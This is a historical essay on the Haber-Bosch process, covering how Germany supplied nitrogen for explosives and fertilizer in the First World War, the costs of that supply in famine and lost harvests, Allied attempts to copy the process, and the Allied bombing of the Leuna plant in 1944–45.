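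The hydrogen came from coal. Steam blown over red-hot coke gives carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and BASF developed a second catalyst that made the carbon monoxide react with more steam:

C + H₂O → CO + H₂

CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

Water under pressure washed out the carbon dioxide. A copper solution removed the last of the carbon monoxide, which would have ruined the iron catalyst. Making and cleaning the hydrogen cost more than turning it into ammonia.

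### Why the steel burst

Industry had no vessels that could hold hot hydrogen at such pressures. For the first large trial, Bosch's team used two carbon steel tubes with walls about 3 centimetres thick. They heated the tubes from outside, in a reinforced concrete chamber far from the busy parts of the works, and each tube burst after 80 hours.

They suspected the nitrogen, but analysis found none in the damaged steel. Bosch had trained as a metallurgist, so he examined the metal under a microscope, which chemical engineers rarely did at the time. The inner part of the wall had lost its carbon, the ingredient that makes steel strong. Hydrogen had seeped into the hot metal and combined with the carbon to form methane, which was trapped at very high pressure and cracked the steel. The damage spread outwards until the undamaged part of the wall was too thin to hold.

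Other metals either failed as well or let the hydrogen straight through. In early 1911 Bosch and his chief engineer, Franz Lappe, designed a vessel with two walls that could tolerate the damage. A thin lining of soft steel, which contains little carbon, kept in nearly all the gas, and a thick jacket of ordinary steel around it withstood the pressure. The hydrogen that seeped through the lining ran along grooves on its outer surface and escaped through small holes in the jacket, so it never built up enough pressure to attack the jacket. The lining still became brittle, but the gas pressed it so tightly against the jacket that it could not break open.

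This did not end the explosions. Heating from the outside still weakened the jackets, and some buckled and cracked. Bosch's team moved the heat inside by burning a little of the hydrogen in the vessel itself. They later found that in larger vessels the reaction gave off enough heat to keep itself going. The compressors also had to be improved. Existing types handled air, so leaks had not mattered much, and they ran for half a day at most. After years of work, BASF had 3,000-horsepower machines that ran for six months without stopping. It also had to design its own valves and measuring instruments, because a stoppage anywhere upset the whole plant for hours.

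The first full-scale plant, at Oppau near Ludwigshafen, started up on 9 September 1913. It made 20 tonnes of ammonia a day at first and soon 30, all for fertilizer.

### From ammonia to acid

The standard way to turn ammonia into nitric acid was Ostwald's platinum method. The ammonia burns to nitric oxide, which takes up more oxygen and then dissolves in water:

4NH₃ + 5O₂ → 4NO + 6H₂O

2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂

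3NO₂ + H₂O → 2HNO₃ + NO

The first large plant of this kind, at Gerthe in the Ruhr, used ammonia from coke ovens and made 1,495 tonnes of acid in 1911. Its monthly output contained about 28 tonnes of nitrogen on average. In late 1914 the army needed at least 12,000 tonnes of explosives a month, which would contain about 2,200 tonnes of nitrogen if all of it was TNT. Acid plants therefore had to grow about eightyfold within months. The platinum they needed came mainly from the Ural Mountains in Russia, now an enemy.

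However, platinum is a catalyst, so a plant does not use it up the way it uses up ammonia. Ostwald's strips lasted four to six weeks, and the gauzes in later wartime plants lasted up to six months. A platinum shortage therefore makes it hard to open new plants but does not immediately stop old ones.

BASF used catalysts that did not need platinum. In July 1914, days before the war, Mittasch and Christoph Beck found that iron oxide worked with a suitable additive, and BASF also had an efficient catalyst of iron and bismuth. Relying on these catalysts, Bosch promised the government in October that an enlarged Oppau plant would meet much of the army's need by the spring. Acid production began in May 1915, a month or two late. Bosch had been reluctant to share his methods, but he eventually gave other firms the catalyst results, and Bayer started a similar plant that year.

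Water was a further problem. Absorbing the gases produces dilute acid, and boiling cannot raise its strength above 68.5%, because at that point acid and water boil off together. TNT needs stronger acid, and nitroglycerine, used in propellants, needs it at 98 or 99%. At first factories turned the dilute acid into sodium nitrate, dried it, and treated it with sulphuric acid, as they had done with nitrate from Chile. In 1915 BASF replaced these steps with a tower in which sulphuric acid held back the water while steam drove off concentrated nitric acid.

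The dye company Hoechst kept using platinum as its catalyst and still made more nitric acid than BASF. Late in 1914 it bought almost half of a cyanamide works at Knapsack, near Cologne, and turned the ammonia from there into acid. By 1918 Hoechst had 252 converters, each fitted with a platinum gauze, and was making 375 tonnes of nitric acid a day, compared with BASF's 140. BASF's catalyst was most valuable early on, when nobody could be sure of getting enough platinum.

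### Contracts, subsidies and rivals

The chemist Emil Fischer reviewed the nitrogen supply for Walther Rathenau, the head of the War Raw Materials Office, who came from the electrical company AEG. On 1 October, Fischer recommended using the Haber-Bosch process on a large scale and converting the ammonia to acid, although the conversion was far from perfected. When Bosch went to the War Ministry, he had to explain to senior officers what explosives consist of and why the nitric acid for them depended on Chilean nitrate.

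Haber ran the chemical section of Rathenau's office. On 24 October he drafted a contract with BASF on the government's behalf, while he was earning royalties on the process. The two sides renegotiated the contract to allow for a larger expansion, and by mid-January 1915 the subsidy had risen from 4 million to 6 million marks. Fischer had urged Bosch to start building before anyone signed.

Rathenau preferred cyanamide. With his backing, the Treasury commissioned Caro's company on 5 March 1915 to build and run two state-owned works, at Piesteritz on the Elbe and at Chorzów in Upper Silesia. Rathenau went back to AEG that month, and both works were producing by the end of the year. The Treasury's decision too involved a conflict of interest, because Karl Helfferich, who ran the Treasury, had been on the board of Deutsche Bank, a large investor in cyanamide. But it was reasonable to order more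 of a process that already worked on a large scale, and Travis thinks so too.

Haber was meanwhile looking for a weapon that did not need nitrogen, partly because explosives for shells were scarce. German dye factories had plenty of chlorine, and on 22 April 1915 his troops released it from nearly 6,000 cylinders near Ypres, killing about a thousand people. Gas failed as a substitute for explosives, since it had hardly any effect on the outcome of the war.

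Oppau reached 80 tonnes of ammonia a day by January 1916, but it was within range of French aircraft, which had first bombed it on 27 May 1915. Bosch therefore pressed for a second plant at Leuna, in central Germany, which had water and brown coal nearby. Helfferich wanted the state to own it, but BASF refused. Under the agreement of 10 April 1916, BASF agreed to build the plant with government subsidies, and the government promised to buy the plant's entire output. That promise may have been worth as much as the subsidies, because it removed the risk that cheap Chilean nitrate would return before BASF had recovered its investment. Construction began in May, and the first tank wagons of ammonia left Leuna for the acid plant at Ludwigshafen on 27 April 1917.

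### How much each process contributed

After the war, people on both sides gave the Haber-Bosch process nearly all the credit. Herbert Levinstein, a British chemical manufacturer, said that Germany would have collapsed after the Battle of the Marne, in September 1914, without Oppau. The physicist Max Planck reportedly told a memorial meeting for Haber in 1935 that without the process Germany would have collapsed within the first three months of the war.

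Production figures rule this out. At 20 tonnes a day, Oppau's ammonia contained about 500 tonnes of nitrogen a month, less than a quarter of the army's minimum need in late 1914. BASF also could not turn the ammonia into nitric acid on any scale before May 1915, so Oppau can have contributed almost nothing to the supply of shells during Planck's three months.

Hindenburg's letter is the best source on the middle of the war. The table converts the letter's figures to nitrogen, which makes up 14/17 of the weight of ammonia.

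| Source, September 1916 | Ammonia, tonnes a month | Nitrogen, tonnes a month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coke ovens | 8,000 | 6,600 | 45% |
| Haber-Bosch process (Oppau) | 5,000 | 4,100 | 28% |
| Cyanamide process | 4,700 | 3,900 | 27% |
| Total | 17,700 | 14,600 | 100% |

Two years into the war, the Haber-Bosch process still supplied little more than a quarter of Germany's ammonia. Its share of the ammonia used for explosives was larger, because most coke-oven ammonia went to farms. But the cyanamide works, which supplied nearly as much as the Haber-Bosch plant at Oppau, also made ammonia for explosives.

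Leuna changed this. Harold Hartley, a British chemist who inspected German factories in February 1919, reported that by the end of the war the country was making 650 tonnes of synthetic ammonia a day, 250 at Oppau and 400 at Leuna. Over a year that comes to

650 × 365 × 14/17 ≈ 195,000 tonnes of nitrogen.

By then the cyanamide works could make about 600,000 tonnes a year. At 20 to 23% nitrogen, that output would contain 120,000 to 138,000 tonnes of nitrogen, but the works probably made less because coal and power were short. Coke ovens added about 79,000 tonnes if they were still producing at their 1916 rate. On these figures, the Haber-Bosch process supplied roughly half of the total.

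Hartley's figure of 400 tonnes a day for Leuna may be too high. Travis also says that an extension raising the plant's capacity from 75,000 to 160,000 tonnes a year was not in service when the war ended, and Hartley's figure would have required most of that extension. If Leuna was still limited to 75,000 tonnes, the two plants together produced about 137,000 to 150,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, depending on whether the 75,000 tonnes refers to ammonia or nitrogen. That is only slightly more than the cyanamide works could have made at full capacity. The Haber-Bosch process was probably still the largest source, but its lead would have been small.

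Nitric acid output can give a false impression of where the ammonia came from. Hoechst made almost three times as much acid as BASF in 1918, but some of its ammonia came from BASF. The two firms' combined output of 515 tonnes of acid a day required at least 139 tonnes of ammonia. Oppau alone could have supplied that, though in 1916 it would have had nothing left for other uses.

### Would Germany have lost in 1915?

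Germany would almost certainly not have run out of shells in 1915 if it had lacked only the Haber-Bosch process. The judgement Bastias Saavedra cites, that Germany would have lost by that year without synthetic nitrogen, is therefore too imprecise. Coke ovens and gasworks had supplied 92,000 tonnes of nitrogen in 1913, or about 7,700 tonnes a month, and the government's target for the new acid plants was 4,300 tonnes a month. Germany could have met that target from these sources alone, without Oppau or cyanamide, if it had been willing to divert more than half of their ammonia from farmers and able to build the acid plants.

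If Germany had been unable to turn ammonia into nitric acid, the judgement would have been right. Ammonia could not have replaced the nitrate, and the explosives makers would have stopped when their stocks ran out. Ostwald's reaction, which made the acid from ammonia, therefore did more than Haber's to keep Germany fighting in 1915, though it gets much less attention.

BASF deserves some credit for that year because its acid catalyst was an alternative to platinum, but it is hard to tell how much credit. The owners of the Gerthe plant had offered to build twenty more plants, which together would have made 6,000 tonnes of sodium nitrate a month from coke-oven ammonia. That is only about 1,000 tonnes of nitrogen, less than half of the army's minimum need, and firms competing for contracts tended to exaggerate. Without an alternative to platinum, the army might well have run short. But Hoechst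 found enough platinum to become the largest producer, and the government would have searched harder for platinum if there had been no alternative.

Haber-Bosch became more important each year after that. Replacing Oppau's output of September 1916 with cyanamide would have taken about 250,000 tonnes of it a year, or nearly one and a half more works as large as Piesteritz eventually became. Germany could have done this, but it would have needed a great deal of coal and labour. Replacing the 195,000 tonnes of nitrogen in Hartley's 1918 figure would have taken at least another 850,000 tonnes of cyanamide a year, more than the whole industry could make. By then Germany could have done without the process only by giving up a large part of either its shells or its harvest.

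### Why the replacement came in time

The slowest part of the work was over before the war began. The table compares how long the main projects took.

| Project | Start | First production | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haber-Bosch process, from Haber's demonstration to Oppau | July 1909 | September 1913 | 50 months |
| Nitric acid at BASF, from Bosch's promise | October 1914 | May 1915 | 7 months |
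| State cyanamide works, from the order | March 1915 | End of 1915 | About 9 months |
| Leuna, from the start of construction | May 1916 | April 1917 | 11 months |

Germany's stock of nitrate lasted for months, long enough to build acid plants but far too short to invent the Haber-Bosch process. If the war had broken out in 1910, the army would have had to rely on coke ovens and cyanamide, and BASF would not have had its catalyst for making nitric acid. The army benefited from the process by luck, since BASF had developed it to sell fertilizer.

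Germany also benefited from already having firms that could do the work. Krupp could forge the huge converters, and the engineering firm Bamag built equipment for hydrogen and nitric acid. The government nearly wasted this advantage by calling up the dye companies' chemists at the start of the war, but it later released many of them from the army.

All three processes used materials that Germany had at home, so the blockade could not cut off any of the main ingredients except platinum. Coal supplied the ammonia from coke ovens, the carbide and much of the electricity for cyanamide, and the hydrogen for the Haber-Bosch process. A coal shortage could therefore reduce every source at once, and coal was short in the last two years of the war.

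The government paid for much of the rest. An American delegation that visited Oppau in June 1919 heard that the government had advanced more than 200 million marks for the plant, over thirty times the subsidy in the January 1915 contract. No private company would have built so much so quickly for a market that might disappear when the war ended.

### Allied attempts to copy the process

The Allies knew the chemistry. The Japanese chemist Setsuro Tamaru, who had worked with Haber's group from 1908 to 1914, lectured in Liverpool in November 1915 on his measurements for the ammonia reaction. Harold Greenwood, who led the British work on making ammonia, had worked with Haber just before the war. *Working with hydrogen under pressure*, an American patent by Bosch and Lappe (1913), had even made public part of the solution to the steel problem, a lining inside the steel vessel with nitrogen flowing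 behind it.

They lacked what BASF had learned by building the plant, such as how to make the converters and the catalyst and keep everything running, and the patents did not contain these details. British researchers began in June 1916, and by March 1918 they believed, with some hesitation, that they could build a commercial plant. By the end of the war they had made only a small amount of ammonia in the laboratory. Frequent changes of management had not helped. They had solved the easier half of the problem, turning ammonia into acid over platinum, by the middle of 1917.

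The Allies also had less reason to hurry, because Chilean nitrate kept arriving. France had plenty of hydroelectric power and increased its output of cyanamide, which could be made without high pressure, from 7,500 tonnes in 1913 to 100,000 tonnes in 1917. Britain had little hydroelectric power. *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922) said that Britain alone among the Allies had "failed most signally to do her share of the work".

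The United States tried both processes at almost the same time and in the same place, which allows an unusually clean comparison. President Woodrow Wilson chose Sheffield, Alabama, as the site in September 1917, according to ROAR's *Nitrate Plant*, a collection of construction photographs. Nitrate Plant No. 1 was to use a modified Haber-Bosch process designed by the General Chemical Company, which had been studying high-pressure ammonia since 1913. The plant was partly complete by September 1918, but it never worked properly because of faults in the converters and the catalyst, and the government abandoned it.

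Nitrate Plant No. 2, at nearby Muscle Shoals, used the cyanamide process. A subsidiary of the American Cyanamid Company, which already ran a works in Ontario, began designing the plant in December 1917 and broke ground on 3 February 1918. It brought in 25,000 workers and kept building through constant rain and the influenza epidemic. The carbide furnaces started up in late October. The plant made its first nitric acid on 19 November, eight days after the armistice, and its first ammonium nitrate on 25 November. Its planned output was 110,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate a year.

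Both plants had government money, and the United States had plenty of coal and engineers. The main difference was that American Cyanamid had run its process before, while General Chemical was trying to reproduce a process that only BASF had made work on a large scale. More money probably would not have made up for that lack of experience within a year.

Even after the war, Britain took years to copy the process. A team from the British chemical firm Brunner Mond spent more than five weeks at Oppau in 1919, but the French, who occupied the area and had their own commercial interests, would not let anyone take equipment apart to measure it. The team locked its notes and drawings in a railway wagon, and thieves sawed through the floor and stole them. In December 1920 Brunner Mond paid two engineers from Alsace for detailed drawings of Leuna. It began making ammonia at Billingham, in the north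 of England, in 1923, ten years after Oppau opened.

Other inventors had more success by designing their own equipment. Luigi Casale in Italy and Georges Claude in France used the same reaction with different converters and catalysts, and Casale's version was simpler than BASF's. The French government's ammonia plant at Toulouse, which opened in 1927, used Casale's design, although BASF had agreed in 1919 to provide technical help. BASF still made 90% of the world's synthetic ammonia in 1928, but by 1931 its share had fallen below half.

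## How Germany divided its nitrogen between shells and harvests

A tonne of ammonia contains about 0.82 tonnes of nitrogen. An explosives works could turn that into at most 4.5 tonnes of TNT, or a farmer could spread it on his fields as ammonium sulphate. Modern field trials usually find that each kilogram of nitrogen adds 10 to 30 kilograms of grain. At 20 kilograms, the tonne of ammonia would add about 16.5 tonnes of grain, enough to give 90 people half a kilogram a day for a year.

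Davis (2014), in *Food and Nutrition (Germany)*, describes civilian officials deferring to the military as it took nitrogen, draught horses and labourers from the farms. Until 1915 farmers got most of the ammonia because explosives makers had little use for it. That changed with the new acid plants, which, Fehr points out, moved nitrogen from civilian to military use without adding to the country's supply. The army also had the more urgent claim, since a shortage of shells would be felt within weeks but a shortage of fertilizer only at the next harvest. The Prussian agriculture ministry did see the danger, and in December 1914 it arranged state loans to expand cyanamide and ammonia production.

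### How much reached the farms

Fehr gives Germany's nitrogen output for each year but not the farmers' share, so the last two columns of this table are rough estimates. Farms needed about 200,000 tonnes a year before the war.

| Year | German output, tonnes of nitrogen | Left for farms, tonnes | Share of pre-war need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 96,000 | 72,000 | 36% |
| 1916 | 153,000 | 53,000 to 101,000 | 27 to 51% |
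| 1917 | 169,000 | 69,000 to 117,000 | 35 to 59% |
| 1918 | 184,000 | 84,000 to 132,000 | 42 to 66% |

The estimate for 1915 assumes that the acid plants' output rose steadily from nothing in February to 4,300 tonnes of nitrogen a month in December, and that old nitrate stocks met the rest of the army's need. For the later years, the higher figure assumes that the army took no more than 4,300 tonnes a month, which is too little because acid output kept growing. The lower figure assumes that the army took 100,000 tonnes a year, since Fehr thinks Germany's total need rose from just over 200,000 tonnes to well over 300,000. He reports that in some years farms received only about a third of their pre-war need, which fits the table.

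Kramer is far more optimistic, writing that by the end of 1915 German industry was producing 90% of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70% of what farming needed. The first figure is plausible, because the acid plants reached their target that December. The second is not plausible, because 70% of 200,000 tonnes is 140,000 tonnes, nearly 50% more than the whole country made in 1915. Even the highest estimate for 1918 is lower than that.

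The most likely explanation for Kramer's percentages, which he got from the military historian Hew Strachan, is that someone mistook planned production for actual output. According to Fehr, the contracts of 1914 and 1915 were supposed to raise cyanamide production to 86,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year and Haber-Bosch production to 56,000. Adding ammonia from coal and subtracting the army's 52,000 tonnes would have left farms about 159,000 tonnes, or 80% of their need. Kramer also says that BASF increased its output to 200,000 tonnes a year, but according to Fehr that was a target set in 1918, when BASF made 94,000 tonnes.

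The difference matters because Kramer uses these figures to argue that Germany successfully replaced the imported nitrate, as it did for the army. He adds that nitrate was only one of three main types of artificial fertilizer, and that Germany had its own potash and phosphate. But other nutrients cannot make up for a lack of nitrogen, as chemists had known since the nineteenth century.

### What the missing nitrogen cost in grain

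Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, give German harvests as a percentage of the 1913 level.

| Year | Rye | Wheat | Oats | Potatoes | All farm output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 85 | 86 | 93 | 85 | 89 |
| 1915 | 75 | 84 | 62 | 100 | 85 |
| 1916 | 73 | 68 | 73 | 47 | 65 |
| 1917 | 58 | 50 | 38 | 65 | 60 |
| 1918 | 66 | 56 | 49 | 56 | 60 |

The 1914 crop was well below that of 1913, even though farmers had already fertilized it when the war began. So 1913 was probably an unusually good year, and the table somewhat exaggerates the wartime losses.

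Fehr puts the annual shortage of nitrogen at roughly 100,000 tonnes, most of it borne by farms. At 20 tonnes of grain per tonne of nitrogen, that comes to

100,000 × 20 = 2 million tonnes of grain a year.

Germany harvested about 12 million tonnes of rye and 4.7 million tonnes of wheat in 1913. In 1917 the combined harvest was roughly 7.4 million tonnes smaller. If all the missing nitrogen would have gone to these two crops, and each tonne of it would have added 20 tonnes of grain, the nitrogen shortage explains about 27% of that loss. The share is 14% if each tonne would have added 10 tonnes of grain, and 41% if it would have added 30.

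The real share was probably lower, because oats, potatoes and sugar beet needed nitrogen too. Farmers also planted less land, which reduced the need for fertilizer. On the other hand, several years of too little fertilizer deplete the soil, and a one-year response leaves that out. A range of a tenth to a quarter seems reasonable, but it is a rough estimate.

The largest one-year fall in the grain harvest supports the same conclusion. German rye and wheat output dropped by about 3.4 million tonnes between 1916 and 1917. The nitrogen supply to farms fell by at most 32,000 tonnes between those years, the difference between the highest estimate for 1916 and the lowest for 1917. That would account for 640,000 tonnes of grain, less than a fifth of the drop.

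### Men, horses and prices

Labour was the biggest loss for German farms. The League of Nations' *Agricultural Production in Continental Europe during the 1914-18 War* (1943) cites an estimate that the German army took 3.3 million of the 5.2 million men who worked on farms. By 1918 about 900,000 prisoners of war were working on farms, but not very productively. German women could not fill the gap as British women did, because most farm women were already doing the work before the war. The army also took horses, which left fewer animals to pull ploughs.

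Kramer reports that the area under wheat fell by 32%, under potatoes by 31% and under rye by 23%. His figures come from Westphalia, in the west, and he assumes other regions were similar. The League of Nations found a smaller decline in eastern Germany, so the national decline was probably a little smaller than his figures suggest.

France makes a useful comparison because it could still import by sea. In German districts that harvested 1.5 to 2 tonnes of cereals per hectare in 1913, yields were 25 to 35% lower in 1917. In French districts in the same range, they were 32% lower. France had mobilised an even larger share of its farm workers, and the Allies were using most of their Chilean nitrate for explosives. The League warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between countries, since the mix of causes differed. Still, the similar declines suggest that the blockade was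 probably not the main reason German yields fell.

Within Germany, yields fell most, by up to 43%, in the districts where they had been highest before the war. This would be expected if fertilizer and labour were both short, because those districts had used the most of both.

The government made the fertilizer shortage worse. In December 1914 a commission of experts and officials recommended killing pigs because they ate grain and potatoes that people could eat. By the middle of April 1915 farmers had slaughtered 9 million. Some reduction was unavoidable, because Germany had been importing about 6 million tonnes of fodder a year. But the slaughter also deprived farms of manure, a source of nitrogen, just as the army was taking chemical nitrogen for shells.

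Price controls also backfired. When officials capped the price of one product, farmers switched to products without a cap, fed the crop to their animals or sold it on the black market. They had little reason to earn more money, since factories working for the army made few things they wanted to buy. The authorities added more controls, and by 1916 there was a War Corporation for Sauerkraut. After a heavy snowfall, Berliners joked that the best way to clear the streets would be to set up an Imperial Snow Corporation. Davis doubts that anyone can say whether an uncontrolled market would have done better, and poor families could hardly have paid free-market prices.

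Britain discouraged farm workers from enlisting and lost only about a fifth of its hired farm labour. Keeping these workers, guaranteeing prices and ploughing up pasture helped raise its wheat harvest from 1.5 million tons in 1913 to 2.4 million in 1918.

### Hunger and the number of deaths

The potato harvest of 1916 was less than half that of the year before. A nitrogen shortage cannot explain so sudden a failure, which suggests disease or bad weather. City people ate swedes, which Germans had mostly grown as fodder, through the very cold winter that followed, remembered as the turnip winter. Coal was also short because a new armaments drive, the Hindenburg Programme, had overloaded the railways. There were still potatoes in the countryside, and Kramer cites research that blames farmers in the surplus regions for hoarding their crop or feeding it to livestock.

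Official rations fell to 1,344 calories a day in the autumn of 1916 and to about 1,100 the following summer. Nobody could live on that for long, so people who could afford to bought food on the black market. Meat that had cost just over one mark in Berlin before the war cost more than 25 marks on the city's black market by September 1918. A medical officer in Wiesbaden reported in April 1917 that healthy adults had often lost sixty pounds since the war began. Some people in institutions, who had only their rations, starved to death. Combat troops had no serious deficiencies in their diet.

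Estimates of civilian deaths from hunger and related disease range from 478,500 to 800,000. The Reich Health Office published the best-known figure, 762,796, five weeks after the armistice. It attributed all these excess civilian deaths to the blockade, which it called contrary to international law in the title of its study. The round figure of 800,000 also goes back to German sources from just after the war. One historian who repeats it, Charles Paul Vincent, admits it may be too high. The lowest estimate is by the historian Jay Winter, from a 1997 book on Paris, London and Berlin during the war. Kramer cites it without explaining how Winter reached it.

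All such figures depend on how many deaths would be expected without the war. Counting only women keeps soldiers' deaths out of the total. Davis gives about 468,000 deaths of female civilians in 1916, 523,000 in 1917 and 644,000 in 1918. The last two years together had 231,000 more deaths than they would have had at the 1916 level, or about 286,000 more than at the lower death rate of 1913.

Influenza complicates the count further. It killed about 175,000 German civilians in the last months of the war. Hunger made people more likely to catch influenza and to die of it, but the disease also killed well-fed people. In England and Wales, where food was adequate, female deaths rose from 11.4 per thousand in 1917 to 14.6 in 1918, only slightly less than the German rise from 17.6 to 21.6. The German rise in 1917 is better evidence of hunger, because it came before the epidemic. The rate went up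 by 2.4 per thousand that year, while the English rate fell slightly.

### What caused the hunger

Germany had grown about 80% of its food before the war, so even a complete loss of imports could not have produced shortages on this scale. German writers blamed the blockade for the shortages from the first months of the war, and many historians have followed them. The timing fits their view, since deaths rose as imports fell.

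Broadberry and Vonyó calculate how much of Germany's loss of food came from home production and how much from imports. Home production supplied 80% of food and fell by 40%, which removed 32% of the pre-war supply. Imports supplied 20% and fell by 61%, which removed another 12.2%. Imports therefore account for 12.2/44.2, or about 28%, of the loss. They attribute 17.5 to 27.6% to the blockade. Harrison gets almost the same result in calories, attributing 10.8 trillion of the 39.8 trillion lost between 1913 and 1917 to imports and the rest to mobilisation.

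The army took the farmers' ammonia because the blockade had cut off the army's nitrate supply, so the blockade was partly responsible for the lost fertilizer. Both calculations count that fertilizer only as part of mobilisation. If the missing nitrogen explains between a tenth and a quarter of the fall in home production, attributing that part to the blockade raises the blockade's share of the loss from 28% to between 35 and 46%. This is probably the most important correction to their estimate, and it still leaves more than half of the loss to other causes.

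Kramer rightly points out that Germany lost many imports simply by going to war with its suppliers. Russia had supplied a quarter of Germany's imported wheat in 1912 and almost half of its imported bran. But he goes too far when he concludes that the blockade made very little difference because the 5,181 tonnes of fats that got through in 1917 came to only 77 grams per person. Before the war Germany had imported about 755,000 tonnes of fats and oils a year. If only 5,181 tonnes arrived, almost all of that supply had been cut off, whether by the blockade or by the war itself. Part of it had come from neutral countries such as Argentina, which would presumably have kept selling to Germany if there had been no blockade.

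The historian Avner Offer argued that Germans ate less and were sometimes hungry but did not starve. That seems fair for the average person, and it explains why the country could keep fighting for so long. But we can infer little from an average about the patients who had only their rations, or about the old and the poor in the cities.

In a 2005 overview of the war economies, Broadberry and Harrison instead thought there was still enough food for everybody, but farmers preferred to eat it themselves rather than sell it for a low return, and people in cities had lost their means of getting it. This explains why small towns and villages suffered much less. Kramer accepts the point but objects that output did fall, and the harvest figures support him.

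Russia is the best evidence for those who blame the war economy. It had been a major food exporter and did not need imports, yet by 1916 its cities were also short of food. Its army had taken the men and horses, and its railways were breaking down.

### Whether hunger decided the war

The army did not run out of shells after 1915, so if the loss of nitrate weakened the army later, it did so through the civilians who bore the shortages and made its weapons.

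The blockade's toll on German civilians is easy to show, but Harrison admits that the effect on the army is harder to prove. Researchers have tried to trace the damage all the way to fighting power only for the Second World War. The timing also makes it harder to argue that hunger ended the war in 1918. Food was scarce that year, but the supply was somewhat better than in the turnip winter, as Albrecht Philipp, a member of parliament, told a committee of inquiry in 1927. After the armistice the army still held 1.5 million tonnes of food.

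Kramer says that civilian morale did not influence the high command's decision to stop fighting. The Allies were winning on the battlefield, and the German army was running short of petrol, lubricants and rubber. In October 1918 Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a group of armies, warned that without Romanian petrol the air force would be grounded within two months. Harrison (2014), in *Myths of the Great War*, also rejects the idea that the blockade starved Germany out of the war.

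Hunger still mattered. Davis shows that soldiers were angry about their families' hunger and felt the state had broken its promise to look after them. She thinks the shortages helped bring down the regime. The generals had good reason to play down the effects of hunger before the armistice and to exaggerate them afterwards, when they claimed the home front had betrayed an undefeated army.

Much of the blockade's effect also depended on the fighting. German industry made 153,000 tonnes of nitrogen in 1916. Without a war to supply, that would have met three-quarters of farms' peacetime needs with no imports. Farmers went short because fighting the Allied armies kept up a demand for shells that Germany could meet only by taking nitrogen, men and horses from farms.

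## The bombing of Leuna, 1944 to 1945

Germany no longer needed Chilean nitrate when the Allies blockaded it again in the Second World War. In early 1944 German plants were making about 75,000 tons of nitrogen a month from coal, air and water, roughly five times the country's output in September 1916. But two plants supplied 60% of it, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945). They were almost certainly Oppau and Leuna, which BASF had built by 1917. The Survey investigated what bombing had done to Germany, sending teams behind the advancing armies to inspect factories, collect records and question officials.

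Fear of another blockade had led Germany to depend on such plants for much more than nitrogen. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) describes how the Nazi government, with 1918 in mind, tried to make the country self-sufficient in iron ore, oil and rubber. Leuna, founded to make ammonia for explosives, had started making petrol from brown coal in 1927. *The United States Army Air Force Bombing Campaign* (Kelly, 2023) recounts that the government greatly enlarged the plant after 1933 and that thirteen other sites adopted its method. These plants replaced supplies that a navy could stop, but they were within reach of bombers. For 1944 Germany expected 7.0 million tons of refined fuel, including 3.8 million from plants of this type, according to *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry* (Parramore, 2012).

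### One gas supply for several products

Methanol and petrol made from coal need hydrogen, just as ammonia does:

CO + 2H₂ → CH₃OH (methanol)

coal + H₂ → liquid fuel

The second reaction, hydrogenation, is needed because coal has less than one hydrogen atom for each carbon atom, while petrol has about two. Workers ground the coal into a paste with oil, and compressors forced hydrogen into it at high pressure.

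The Survey's Oil Division inspected Leuna, and a blog post, *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), reprints its findings. Factories made ammonia and methanol in almost identical equipment, at 200 to 240 atmospheres and about 400°C. At Leuna, 65 generators turned coke, steam and air into gas for all the main products. Most of the generators could switch between making hydrogen and a gas containing nitrogen. In 1943 the plant produced 21,000 tons of nitrogen a month, about a third of Germany's synthetic supply, and 14,900 tons of methanol.

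Sharing equipment saved money and let managers send gas to whichever product was most urgent. It also meant a break in the steam or water supply could stop everything at once. The gas generators and gas-cleaning equipment stood together on 30 acres, and the plant had no spares elsewhere.

Synthetic rubber also depended on hydrogen. The largest works, at Schkopau, made acetylene from calcium carbide, which cyanamide works also used, and turned the acetylene into rubber through several more steps. One of those steps added hydrogen at high pressure, and Schkopau's hydrogen came from Leuna.

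### Twenty-two attacks

Oil was a low priority for Allied bombers until spring 1944. General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic air forces in Europe, wanted to attack the synthetic fuel plants, but General Dwight Eisenhower preferred to bomb railways ahead of the invasion of France. Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, doubted the plants were vulnerable. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Twenty Missions in Hell* (2007), he assumed the Germans had dispersed and protected them. Spaatz won permission for a trial by arguing that German fighters would come up to defend oil and that his own fighters could destroy them.

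The first raid came on 12 May 1944. The German armaments minister, Albert Speer, later recalled telling Hitler that their one hope was that "the other side has an air force General Staff as scatterbrained as ours". The table lists some of the attacks on Leuna recorded in the Oil Division's log.

| Attack | Bombs dropped, tons | Exploded in the plant, tons | Output before, % of normal | Output a week later, % of normal |
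|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | 490 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| 28 May | 133 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 July | 93 | 31 | 76 | 31 |
| 20 July | 361 | 87 | 53 | 35 |
| 28 and 29 July | 2,945 | 291 | 35 | 0 |
| 24 August | 450 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 January 1945 | 2,413 | 260 | 15 | 0 |

Leuna recovered from the May raids to about three-quarters of its normal output, but each later recovery stopped at a lower level because the next attack came before the repairs were complete. Repairs also took longer. After 7 July, the estimate in the log for returning to 80% of capacity was two weeks. After the attacks of 28 and 29 July, it was five months. The plant did not restart until 14 October, and it reached only 28% in November.

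In all, the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, made 6,552 bomber flights and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs. From the first attack to the end of the war, the plant's output averaged 9% of capacity. Only about a tenth of the bombs fell inside the plant. On 2 November 1944, bombers dropped 1,324 tons, of which one ton exploded in the target area. Smoke screens hid the plant, decoy plants nearby drew many of the bombs, and 500 to 600 anti-aircraft guns defended it in the late summer of 1944.

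Production at Leuna stopped whenever more than a ton of bombs hit the plant, mainly because the bombs broke pipes, cables and sewers. The first raid alone broke the steam lines in over 100 places, the water lines in over 50 and the power cables in 100. The heavy compressors mostly survived behind concrete walls, sometimes even when a 500-pound bomb exploded within a yard of them. The Oil Division concluded that the raids stopped production more by using up working hours than by destroying equipment. Kelly, who used German as well as Allied archives, agrees that the core equipment escaped serious damage.

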